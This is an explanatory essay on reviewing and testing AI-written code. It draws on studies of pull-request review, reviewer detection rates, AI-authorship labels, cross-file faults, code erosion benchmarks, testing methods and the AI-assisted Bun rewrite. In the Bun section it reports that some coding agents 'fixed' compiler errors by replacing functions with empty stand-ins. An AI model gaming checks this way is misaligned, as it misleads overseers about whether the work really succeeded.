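Many AI-written pull requests show no sign that a person read them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a large collection of GitHub pull requests that identifies those opened by coding agents. All 33,596 were in projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. The researchers then compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in repositories that had both.

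| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI agents | At least one person took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| Written by agents, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Written by people, repositories with both kinds | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

The last two rows show that people took part about equally often whether an AI or a person had written the change, although the first row alone suggests neglect of AI-written code. But 26 percent of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones.

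These records can both understate and overstate human review. A maintainer may read a change closely and merge it without commenting, which Duma and colleagues had to count as no review. They also had to count a comment that said only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. The data come mostly from open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the reviewing, so they don't contradict Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews at companies grew longer after the companies adopted agents.

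*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about the evidence they want when reviewing pull requests, with the same questions for human-written and AI-written ones. Of these practitioners, 64.9 percent began with less trust in the AI-written ones. For a human-written change, the most common reason for feeling they had checked enough, chosen by 41 percent, was that tests covered the risky behaviour. For an AI-written change, only 24 percent chose tests, and 55 percent wanted to have reasoned through every critical case themselves.

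The survey also asked respondents what they would do about a part that was probably fine but that they couldn't verify in time. For AI-written changes, 44 percent would block approval until somebody had settled the matter, compared with 19 percent for human-written changes. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29 percent mentioned code that was plausible but wrong.

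Respondents gave similar technical reasons for stopping partway through a review of AI-written and human-written changes. Weak or missing tests would stop 47 percent of respondents on an AI-written change and 48 percent on a human-written one, and logic they couldn't follow would stop 46 and 45 percent. The main difference was uncertainty about who was responsible for the code, which would stop 29 percent on an AI-written change and 15 percent on a human-written one.

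Some AI-written changes never get a proper review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues also report what would lead the same 239 people to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. A vague, generic description would put off 65 percent of them, while a very large, undivided change and missing tests would each put off 51 percent. Only 8.4 percent said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such things.

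The respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without more explanation once it had passed the project's automatic checks. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For refactoring, 52 percent were likely to accept a human-written change, compared with 20 percent for an AI-written one. Few respondents were likely to accept security-sensitive code without more explanation, whether a human (8 percent) or an AI (5 percent) had written it.

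These survey answers are self-reported, and the questions put human and AI authorship side by side, which encourages respondents to draw a contrast. The AIDev records show no matching difference in how often people take part in reviews. Reviewers may well demand more of AI-written code, but the survey can't show that they find more of its defects.

### How many defects readers find

In the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 52 of the 106 reviewers (49 percent) found the discount defect and 50 (47 percent) found the shipping defect. One half was therefore a fair guess at the detection rate for defects like these.

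That estimate is probably generous for a casual reader. The five files had 44 to 63 lines each, and participants could understand them without knowing a larger system. The researchers also excluded anyone who made no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so the remaining participants were more diligent than average. A person who skims a few files in an unfamiliar codebase has a harder task and usually makes less effort.

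Twenty-six people found both defects, 50 found just one and 30 found neither. These differences aren't good evidence that some people were better reviewers than others, because a person's result on one file barely predicted their result on the other. If the two results were unrelated, about 25 people would have found both defects and 28 or 29 neither, which is very close to what happened.

Years of professional work, experience with Java, experience of code review and time spent on the review also made no statistically significant difference to the chance of finding either defect. With 106 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience, and knowledge of a particular system or type of bug may matter more than general experience. But a developer's years in the job are a poor substitute for a measured detection rate.

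A second reader helps more. If you picked two of these reviewers at random, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one had found the discount defect, compared with 49 percent for one reviewer. For the shipping defect, the chance would be 72 percent. The gain depends on the two working separately, because a reader who has seen a colleague's approval may look less hard. It also depends on a fair share of people being able to recognise the defect. If almost nobody can, both readers will usually miss it.

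Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) had developers look for vulnerabilities planted in Anchor CMS, a web application for publishing and managing a site's content, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. Work in this area has generally found that reviewers can recognise some kinds of vulnerability, such as those that let an attacker run a script in another user's browser, but miss many others.

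One reason reviewers miss security flaws may be that they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they concentrated on in code review, only 9 mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. The later answers may partly reflect politeness, but the earlier ones suggest that most of these developers don't think of security first when they review code.

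Reminders can help reviewers notice problems they would otherwise miss. Many developers who miss a vulnerability find it when told that the code contains one, though a good number still don't. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues that Fregnan and colleagues describe, reviewers saw an earlier comment pointing out a bug. The comment reminded them of a type of bug they didn't usually look for and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, didn't distract them from other types. A spot-checker who decides in advance to look for a specific problem, such as unchecked user input, will therefore probably find more of it than one who reads with no particular problem in mind.

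Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when code is complicated. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were wrong. The developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex, whereas a cautious reviewer would accept fewer revisions to code that was hard to follow.

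### What an "AI" label changes

Reviewers who distrust AI-written code might read it more carefully if told that a model wrote it. Khojah and colleagues tested this with their 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool, and added an invented prompt. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how the two groups read it had to come from the label or chance.

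An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60 percent) on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) on a 6-line passage. The label made hardly any difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps didn't change, although many participants said they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly.

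The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't count how many the participants found, so their experiment can't show whether the longer look helped. They cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. But in the experiment with the discount and shipping files, people who took longer over the whole review did no better.

In an earlier laboratory experiment, telling people that code was AI-generated did improve their results. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who were told did better. They also used search and tracing tools more often, an average of 4.6 times compared with 2.8, though that difference could be due to chance. Extra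 suspicion may have helped because the students could work on the code as well as look at it.

A label could also make reviewers think worse of the same code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, where 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether to present the author as a beginner ("Level 1") or a very senior ("Principal") engineer, and whether the accompanying message said the author had used AI.

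The mention of AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06), on a scale built from ratings with a standard deviation of 1. The engineers did rate code 0.15 higher and its author's competence 0.18 higher when they believed that the author was a Principal. Engineers of every rank judged the same code less readable and less secure when they believed a beginner had written it.

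The two experiments can both be right because Khojah and colleagues measured where people looked and for how long, while Butler and colleagues measured people's final opinions. Someone can spend an extra 15 seconds on a function, find nothing wrong and give it the same rating as before.

The labels differed too. CodeForgeAI's name and prompt appeared directly above highlighted lines, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt, which takes time. At Microsoft, the disclosure was part of a short message about the change and said that a person had used AI, so a human author was still responsible. Some engineers may have overlooked it, but others evidently noticed, since AI came up in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 on code without it.

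The result may not hold where engineers are less familiar with AI, since 97.8 percent of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues, in which reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9 percent less competent. That difference came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

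The evidence on seniority is less consistent. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review repairs to a Java charting library. The supposed experience of a repair's author changed where the students looked, but not how well they judged the repairs. The students did rate repairs marked high priority above equally good ones marked low priority. Butler and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that students may care less about job titles than people who work under them do.

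Neither the eye-tracking experiment nor the one at Microsoft measured how many seeded defects people found with and without the label. The Microsoft researchers did count comments, and neither label changed the number. Commenting was optional at first, but some engineers left no comment even on code with seeded bugs, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one.

### Why tidy code is weak evidence of correctness

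Reviewers who can't trace every line tend to rely on signs that the author was careful, such as clear names, helpful comments and consistent layout. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that these signs are less reliable in AI-generated code. Spinellis points out that programmers go wrong in many ways, such as forgetting a step or misreading the specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot the mistake. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

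Tidiness is evidence of correctness only if sound code is tidy more often than faulty code is. Suppose that 12 percent of files are defective, and that human authors write 80 percent of their sound files tidily but only 40 percent of their defective ones, because haste causes both mess and mistakes. A tidy file then has about a 6 percent chance of being defective. Now suppose that a model writes 95 percent of its sound files tidily and 90 percent of its defective ones. A tidy file then has about an 11 percent chance of being defective, barely lower than the 12 percent for all files. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a reviewer can learn less from the tidiness of a model's code the more uniformly tidy that code is.

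Code can look neat and still be wrong, as the discount defect shows. The function had a descriptive name and a comment that explained the rule correctly, but the code broke the rule, and about half the reviewers didn't notice. A reader who takes a clear comment as a sign of quality may never compare it with the code.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript with or without comments, then measured how closely their submitted solutions resembled it. Comments significantly affected how much of the code the programmers adopted, whatever their expertise. This might be sensible if the comments helped people understand the code, but a model can generate equally fluent comments when the code is wrong.

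Spinellis also argues that AI removes a natural check on understanding. Programmers who change an unfamiliar system by hand have to understand it first. Reviewers of an AI-written change that has already passed its automatic tests can approve it while wrongly believing that they understand it. Reviewers could always make this mistake with a colleague's work, but the colleague had usually understood the code, whereas the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to try to understand it.

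Most of the psychological research behind this argument is not about code. In the original study of the illusion of explanatory depth, people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis thinks the same is probably true of algorithms and software designs, but does not test this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment with programmers that offers some support. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

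Spinellis infers from research on overconfidence that junior programmers are at greater risk of accepting faulty AI-written code. The file-order experiment does not support this, since experience made no measurable difference. But its files were short and simple, so people may have missed the defects mainly for reasons other than failing to understand the code.

### What reading is good for

Reading is better suited to judging whether people will be able to maintain the code. According to a study by Siy and colleagues cited in *Does Order Matter?*, 75 percent of the problems that code reviews find would make later changes harder but don't stop the program from working. Tests would rarely expose these problems.

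Ratings of maintainability are still opinions, and reviewers can disagree about the same code. The Microsoft experiment suggests that even equally able engineers would tend to rate the same code's readability differently if they were told different things about its author. Reviewers can also be wrong about what makes code easy to maintain. Fry and colleagues, cited by Yabesi and colleagues, studied machine-generated repairs and found signs that the features programmers thought would help with maintenance differed from those that did.

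Anyone who relies on such ratings can check how far they depend on the rater. Two people rate the same files separately, without seeing the author's name or each other's scores. The percentage on which they agree is not enough, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of files on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reviewer calls 80 percent of the files maintainable. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The 80 percent sounded much better. A high kappa would still not prove them right, since both may share the same mistaken idea of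 good code.

Reading can also reveal that the author, human or machine, misunderstood the task. The discount function ran without crashing and gave every customer a plausible price. It would also have passed any tests written by copying what the code did. A reviewer could see that it was wrong only by comparing it with the rule about membership levels.

In the eye-tracking experiment, seven of the 14 participants who used the prompt read the AI-labelled code this way. They treated the prompt as a statement of requirements and looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the tool had done what it was asked. This works only if the prompt asks for the right thing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the most common explanation for why AI-written changes are harder to approve was that the code might not fit the wider project, its business rules or its undocumented constraints. Reviewers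 need to know about these already to notice that an agent has ignored them.

The commenter who reviewed the SQLite imitation knew enough about databases to notice how little its planner could do. A reader without that background could read the same file carefully and not notice that anything was missing.

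## Faults that no single file shows

Sometimes every file in a program is reasonable and the program as a whole is still wrong. Files can rely on each other for a check that none of them makes, or necessary code can be missing. The fault can also come from the build settings, the amount of data the program has to handle, or many inconsistent solutions to the same problem. The sampling formulas don't cover such faults, because they treat each file as either defective or sound.

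### Files that fail together

Suppose a shop's website uses these two files to show customers their invoices.

```python
# invoice_page.py
def show_invoice(request):
    require_login(request)
    invoice = load_invoice(request.invoice_id)
    return render(invoice)

# invoice_store.py
def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    """Return one invoice. Callers decide who may see it."""
    return database.get("invoices", invoice_id)
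```

One file checks that the visitor has logged in. Another fetches an invoice and leaves permissions to the calling code, a common way to organise storage. Neither checks that the invoice belongs to the visitor, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the web address. Someone who opens only one of the files can reasonably assume that the check is in the other.

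A reader has to compare both files to find the fault. In a codebase of 1,000 files, five random files will include both about once in 50,000 tries. Even 500 random files will include both only 25 percent of the time. Following one request through the program works much better, since a reader who traces what happens when a customer opens an invoice will read both files. But a large program has many such paths, and a reader who traces one learns little about the others.

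### Missing code

A website may have no limit on password guesses or no way to restore a lost database. No single file shows this kind of fault, because the fault is missing code. If a reader checks five files and finds no limit on password guesses, the limit could still be in a sixth file, a library or the server's settings. Readers can look for missing code systematically only if they first list what the program needs.

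Liu and colleagues describe a bug in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in the code with a named constant, DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC, but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. Programmers usually welcome named constants because the name explains what the number is for, so anyone who read only the changed line would have seen tidier code and assumed that the constant was defined somewhere else.

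An ordinary checking program can find an undefined constant, but it can find a missing limit on password guesses only if somebody has written down that the website needs one.

### Build settings and libraries

The same source files can behave differently depending on how someone builds or starts the program. In Python, a permission check can be written as an "assert" statement, which stops the program if a condition is false, but Python ignores all assert statements when started with the -O option. In Rust, if a sum is too large for its integer type, a development build stops, but a release build by default continues with a wrong number.

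Most programs also run a lot of code from other people's libraries. A JavaScript project can accept any compatible newer version of a library. Unless the project keeps a lock file, which records exact versions, two people who install it a month apart may run different code. Settings and lock files are quick to find, but spot-checkers trying to see how the program works may never open them. Liu and colleagues left configuration files and bundled libraries out of their analysis, so their figures don't show how often AI-written changes cause problems in those files.

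### A database 20,171 times slower than SQLite

In March 2026 a developer published measurements of another AI-written imitation of SQLite in *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code.* This project was separate from the 19,000-line engine discussed on Hacker News and unrelated to Turso, a company that makes a SQLite-compatible database. The imitation had about 576,000 lines of Rust in 625 files. It compiled, passed its own tests and had all the main parts of a database engine, with the names a database programmer would expect.

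The developer timed one of the simplest database operations, finding rows by primary key (the column that identifies each row). For 100 rows, SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815.43, or 20,171 times as long.

The critic traced the main cause to the query planner. SQLite numbers each row and stores the table in a B-tree, which lets a search skip most of the rows at each step. If a developer declares a column called "id" as an integer primary key, SQLite treats "id" as another name for the row number, so it can find row 5 through the tree. The rewrite also had a B-tree and a correct function for searching it. But a short function in its planner checked whether a query was searching by row number, and it recognised only the built-in names "rowid", "_rowid_" and "oid". Another part of the program had correctly marked "id" as the primary key, but the planner didn't use that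 mark, so the engine scanned the whole table for every lookup by "id".

A casual reader would probably have missed the fault in this function, because the three names are all correct and nothing in the function shows that a fourth case exists. The B-tree code is also correct, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the fault either. To notice the fault, a reader would need to know how SQLite treats primary keys, or compare the planner with the code that marks them. A random sample of five of the 625 files would include the one with this function only 0.8 percent of the time. Tests that check only whether the right row comes back would pass despite the fault.

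The full search accounts for only part of the delay. With 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows, it takes up to 10,000 comparisons, while a tree search takes about 700 steps. That is a factor of 14, which leaves a factor of about 1,400 to explain. The critic also found smaller kinds of waste that added up. The engine copied and recompiled a query each time it ran, allocated new memory for every page it read, and repeatedly reloaded the table definitions. A programmer could defend most of these choices individually as simple or safe.

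The search gets slower as the table grows. In a table of a million rows, one lookup can take a million comparisons, compared with about 20 steps through a tree. A developer who tried the engine on a dozen rows might not notice any delay.

### A two-day review of an AI-written front end

Slowness is easy to measure once somebody tries the program on enough data. Inconsistency between files can go unnoticed for longer, because the program may still work well. Spatie's *Locally great, globally drifting*, published by May 2026, describes a codebase with this inconsistency. Spatie, a web-development company, had used AI to write the entire front end (the part that runs in the user's browser) of There There, a customer-support product. A colleague with more front-end experience then spent two days judging whether it was fit for production.

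The reviewer spent the first few hours without AI, studying the folders, reading a handful of files and working out where they would have put things. They then brought in Claude, mainly to count and list things, such as which files used each supposedly shared component. They also had it write a catalogue of possible problems, about 600 lines long, and began checking the entries one by one. Some were real bugs and others were matters of taste. One entry was about a variable that started as "undefined" when the codebase normally used "null". The reviewer dismissed it because this had happened once and the normal form appeared 30 times. After two days they had not finished checking the catalogue.

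Most files were good when read individually, with uniform names, consistent styling and modern components. The trouble appeared when the reviewer compared them:

- The code had three ways of showing that a list was empty, and one file used all three.
- Two functions turned a time into a phrase such as "just now", with different cut-off points and different capital letters.
- About 12 files showed form errors through a shared component, while more than 15 had their own hand-written version.
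- The ticket code spelled out lists of statuses, such as "open" and "closed", 98 times.
- One folder of settings pages had grown to 75 files, and included billing and much else that belonged elsewhere.

A spot-check could have caught some of this. Someone who opened two random files from the roughly 27 with form errors would have had about an even chance of seeing both methods. But a reader would have had to find both time functions to discover that they disagreed.

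The review also found a real fault of the same type as the invoice example. One piece of code restored a user's unsent draft whenever the reply template changed. The page that supplied the template could create a new copy of it each time the screen updated, and the restoring code treated each new copy as a change. It then replaced whatever the user was typing with the older saved draft.

The reviewer blamed the inconsistency on AI sessions having no shared information. The choices made in each session were sensible, but they were made without information about earlier ones. The reviewer proposed keeping a short set of rules in the repository and giving it to the AI every time, and expected that this would have prevented most of the problems. Spatie had not yet tested this. The review is also one person's judgement of one product, and the reviewer admitted misplacing "temporary" code in the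 same way in other codebases.

Another developer's account, *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, describes the same pattern in a web application. Several functions did nearly the same job. Each made sense on its own, but the model had arranged the steps slightly differently in each one. The developer found the result hard to follow and felt increasingly dependent on the model to change it.

### How much AI-written code repeats

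Larger studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI-written code is more repetitive than human code, partly because they count different kinds of repetition. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for new functions that did the same job as existing ones but were written differently. It used a model to represent each function's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how close each new function was to its nearest match in the existing code. Each pull request got the score of its closest match, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's.

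All 617 of those pull requests came from one Python project, crewAI. The scoring also penalizes large changes, because a pull request with 20 new functions has more chances of a close match than one with two. In a wider set of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less negative than their comments on people's pull requests. They suspect that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether the repository already has code that does the same job.

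*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found more repetition in human code than in AI code. The researchers collected files and functions that were credited to AI in comments, and matched them with code of similar length from the same repositories, written before the first sign of AI use there. About 27.6 percent of lines in the human code were duplicates, compared with 14.3 percent in the AI code. Nearly all of the difference came from passages repeated in different files. The difference remained when the researchers used one human match for each AI sample instead of two.

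Both results can be right. Mao and colleagues used a tool that finds nearly identical passages, which people produce when they copy and paste. Huang and colleagues expected models to repeat the same logic in different words. Such a tool would mostly miss that repetition, and so would a reader who searched for a repeated phrase.

A third result, on duplicated code, is inconclusive. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The share of duplicated lines rose by an estimated 7 percent after adoption, but this could be due to chance. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports file-level copying above 70 percent in most of eight repositories. But the researchers used AI-code detectors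 to identify AI-written code and had no labelled examples to check them against, so the copied code may not have been written by a model.

### Does it take months to see whether code is maintainable?

The developer Alexandru Nedelcu (2026) argues in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* that no quick measurement can show whether code is maintainable. The effects of a bad design appear months or years later, when a small change breaks a distant part of the code or a new feature needs edits in many places. If a good early measure existed, Nedelcu reasons, programmers would already have built it into linters, the programs that flag doubtful code. AI developers have the same problem, because they train models by rewarding good results and can't wait years to find out which results were good. Nedelcu accepts that experienced engineers can often sense trouble early, but thinks nobody can turn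 that intuition into fixed rules.

Some evidence fits the claim about delay. Mao and colleagues found little difference between AI-involved and human-written code in the week after a commit. By 30 and 90 days, developers had revised the AI-involved code more often and more extensively, though a minority of commits accounted for most of this. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7 percent of the issues they traced to AI commits remained in the latest version of the repository. Most of those issues were untidy code that causes no immediate failure, so fixing them was not urgent.

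*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Developers or agents later removed 7.3 percent of the functions and classes that agents had added, typically after 3 days, and 4.1 percent of those that people had added, typically after 34 days. Quick removal could mean that the code was poor, or only that agents work in shorter cycles.

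One reply to Nedelcu is that programs written by people deteriorate too, and that researchers can measure the deterioration as it happens. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grew over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent wrote a tool for searching Python files, then had to extend it to other languages and add search by code structure and automatic repairs. At each stage the agent received only the new requirements and its own earlier code, so it had to work with the results of its earlier decisions.

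The researchers tracked two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Each function then gets a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

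and erosion is the total weight of functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. It rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one big function. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

For comparison, the researchers took up to 30 commits from the history of each of 473 open-source Python repositories.

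| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Erosion rose in just over half of the human repositories, but the agents' code started out worse and deteriorated about five times as fast. The rates are only roughly comparable, because each benchmark stage adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines. The agents also worked without review, while many of the human repositories were established projects with maintainers. Newer models did not always do better. GPT 5.5 averaged 0.49 for erosion, compared with 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex, but Opus got worse, from 0.70 in version 4.5 to 0.76 in version 4.7. All of these models now have successors.

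Telling agents which bad habits to avoid helped at the start, but in most of the experiments the code still got worse from stage to stage. With these instructions, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, though the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. In *agent copy pasta*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski calls agents "exceptionally lazy" about reorganising their code when they extend it.

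These measures show that code is changing in a way that programmers usually dislike, but they don't directly show that it has become harder to maintain. Nedelcu complains that AI tends to split a function into smaller ones that make no sense separately, so a reader has to open all of them to understand any. Such a split can lower erosion. If a program's only function makes 11 decisions, the function's complexity is 12 and the program's erosion is 1, the worst possible score. If an agent cuts the function in two at an arbitrary point, the halves have complexities of 6 and 7, and erosion drops to 0 even if the code is now harder to follow.

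A better early measure would predict how much work later changes will take. A study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a code-checking program rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 42 percent, and both stayed high. Much of that increase came from having more code. In a model that accounted for the growth in code, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9 percent.

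By the model's estimate, doubling a project's complexity cut the lines added the following month by 64.5 percent, across all the projects with and without Cursor. If that is right, maintainers can get a warning about future work by measuring complexity now, instead of waiting years. But lines added are a crude measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few. The data also end in August 2025, before most of the agents in the benchmark existed.

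## What running the code adds: tests and their limits

A test runs a program, or part of one, on a chosen input and compares the result with the result it should give. Take the discount function whose defect about half of the reviewers missed in the file-order experiment. A Python version with the same defect might look like this, followed by a test:

```python
def discounted_price(price, level):
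    """Members at levels 2 to 4 get 10 percent off."""
    if level in (3, 4):
        return price * 0.9
    return price

def test_level_2_gets_discount():
    assert discounted_price(100, 2) == 90
```

The test calls the function with a price of 100 and membership level 2. The result should be 90 under the shop's rule, but the function returns 100, so the test fails and exposes the defect even if nobody has read the function.

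A test also runs code in every file that the program needs for that input. In the invoice example, a reader had to compare two particular files to notice that any customer could open anybody's invoice. A tester can find the same flaw without knowing which files are involved, just by logging in as one customer, requesting another's invoice and checking whether the program refuses. Repeating the test after every change takes almost no effort because a computer can do it.

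A passing test is evidence about one input, and only if the test's expected result is correct. Testers can strengthen that evidence by choosing better inputs, getting the expected results from a more reliable source, or measuring how many faults their tests would detect.

### Ways to strengthen a test suite

Suppose the shop's suite has only two tests, and both pass. One checks that a level 1 customer pays full price, and the other checks that a level 3 customer gets the discount.

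Coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The level 3 test runs the line that applies the discount and the level 1 test runs the last line, so coverage is 100 percent even though level 2 is untested. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't expose a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is right.

Mutation testing measures whether the suite would detect faults. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the suite on each altered version, called a mutant. A test that fails "kills" the mutant, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the level 3 test fail. Changing (3, 4) to (3,) removes the discount for level 4, but both tests still pass, so the suite needs a test for level 4. The mutant with (2, 3, 4) would also pass both tests. A developer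 who looked up the rule to write the missing level 2 test would find that this mutant is right and the original program is wrong.

In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool checks it against hundreds of generated inputs. The rule "Customers at levels 2, 3 and 4 always pay the same price" fails as soon as the tool compares level 2 with level 3. The rule "Nobody pays more at a higher level" also fits the shop's policy, but the faulty function satisfies it, so testing that rule would not expose the defect, however many inputs the tool tried.

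Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and recording crashes, hangs and memory errors. It would not expose the discount defect, because 100 is a plausible price. It is much better suited to code that reads complicated files from untrusted sources. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that runs new lines of the program and generates variations on it, so it gradually reaches code that random text never would.

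Finally, a developer can compare the program with a trusted implementation by giving both the same inputs. If the shop's old system charges a level 2 customer 90 and the new one charges 100, at least one of them is wrong. The developer doesn't have to write out the expected results, but the comparison will miss any fault that both versions share. Timing both versions can also reveal that the new one is slow, as it did with the AI-written imitation of SQLite.

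### The Bun rewrite

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a browser, installs the packages that code needs and runs its tests. Users download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the company benefits if readers find the account impressive.

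Sumner wanted to end a stream of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves. If they release it too early or twice, the program can crash, and if they forget, it uses more and more memory. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that translating it by hand would take three engineers a year.

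He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He also had agents work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. Then he tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it against the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections.

This trial could show that the guide and the division of labour produced acceptable Rust, and so that the full run was worth paying for. It couldn't show that the finished code would be sound. Even if Sumner had picked the three files at random and all three translations had been perfect, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of faulty files would have been 63 percent. The trial also couldn't reveal problems that arise only at scale, such as when agents sharing one copy of the repository began to undo each other's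 work about two minutes into the full run.

Sumner set up four copies with 16 agents on each and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, with two AI reviewers for every change. When they had translated all the files, nothing worked yet, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents "fixed" errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

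Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 comparisons between actual and expected results. In the two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On May 14, 11 days after the work started, the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands and merged the code. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

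Checking continued after the merge. By July, the code had been through 11 rounds of AI security review, and fuzzers had run Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret files) 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. Anthropic put the new version into its coding tool, Claude Code, on June 17. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed this by finding the new version number and 563 Rust file names in his copy of the tool. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on August 20.

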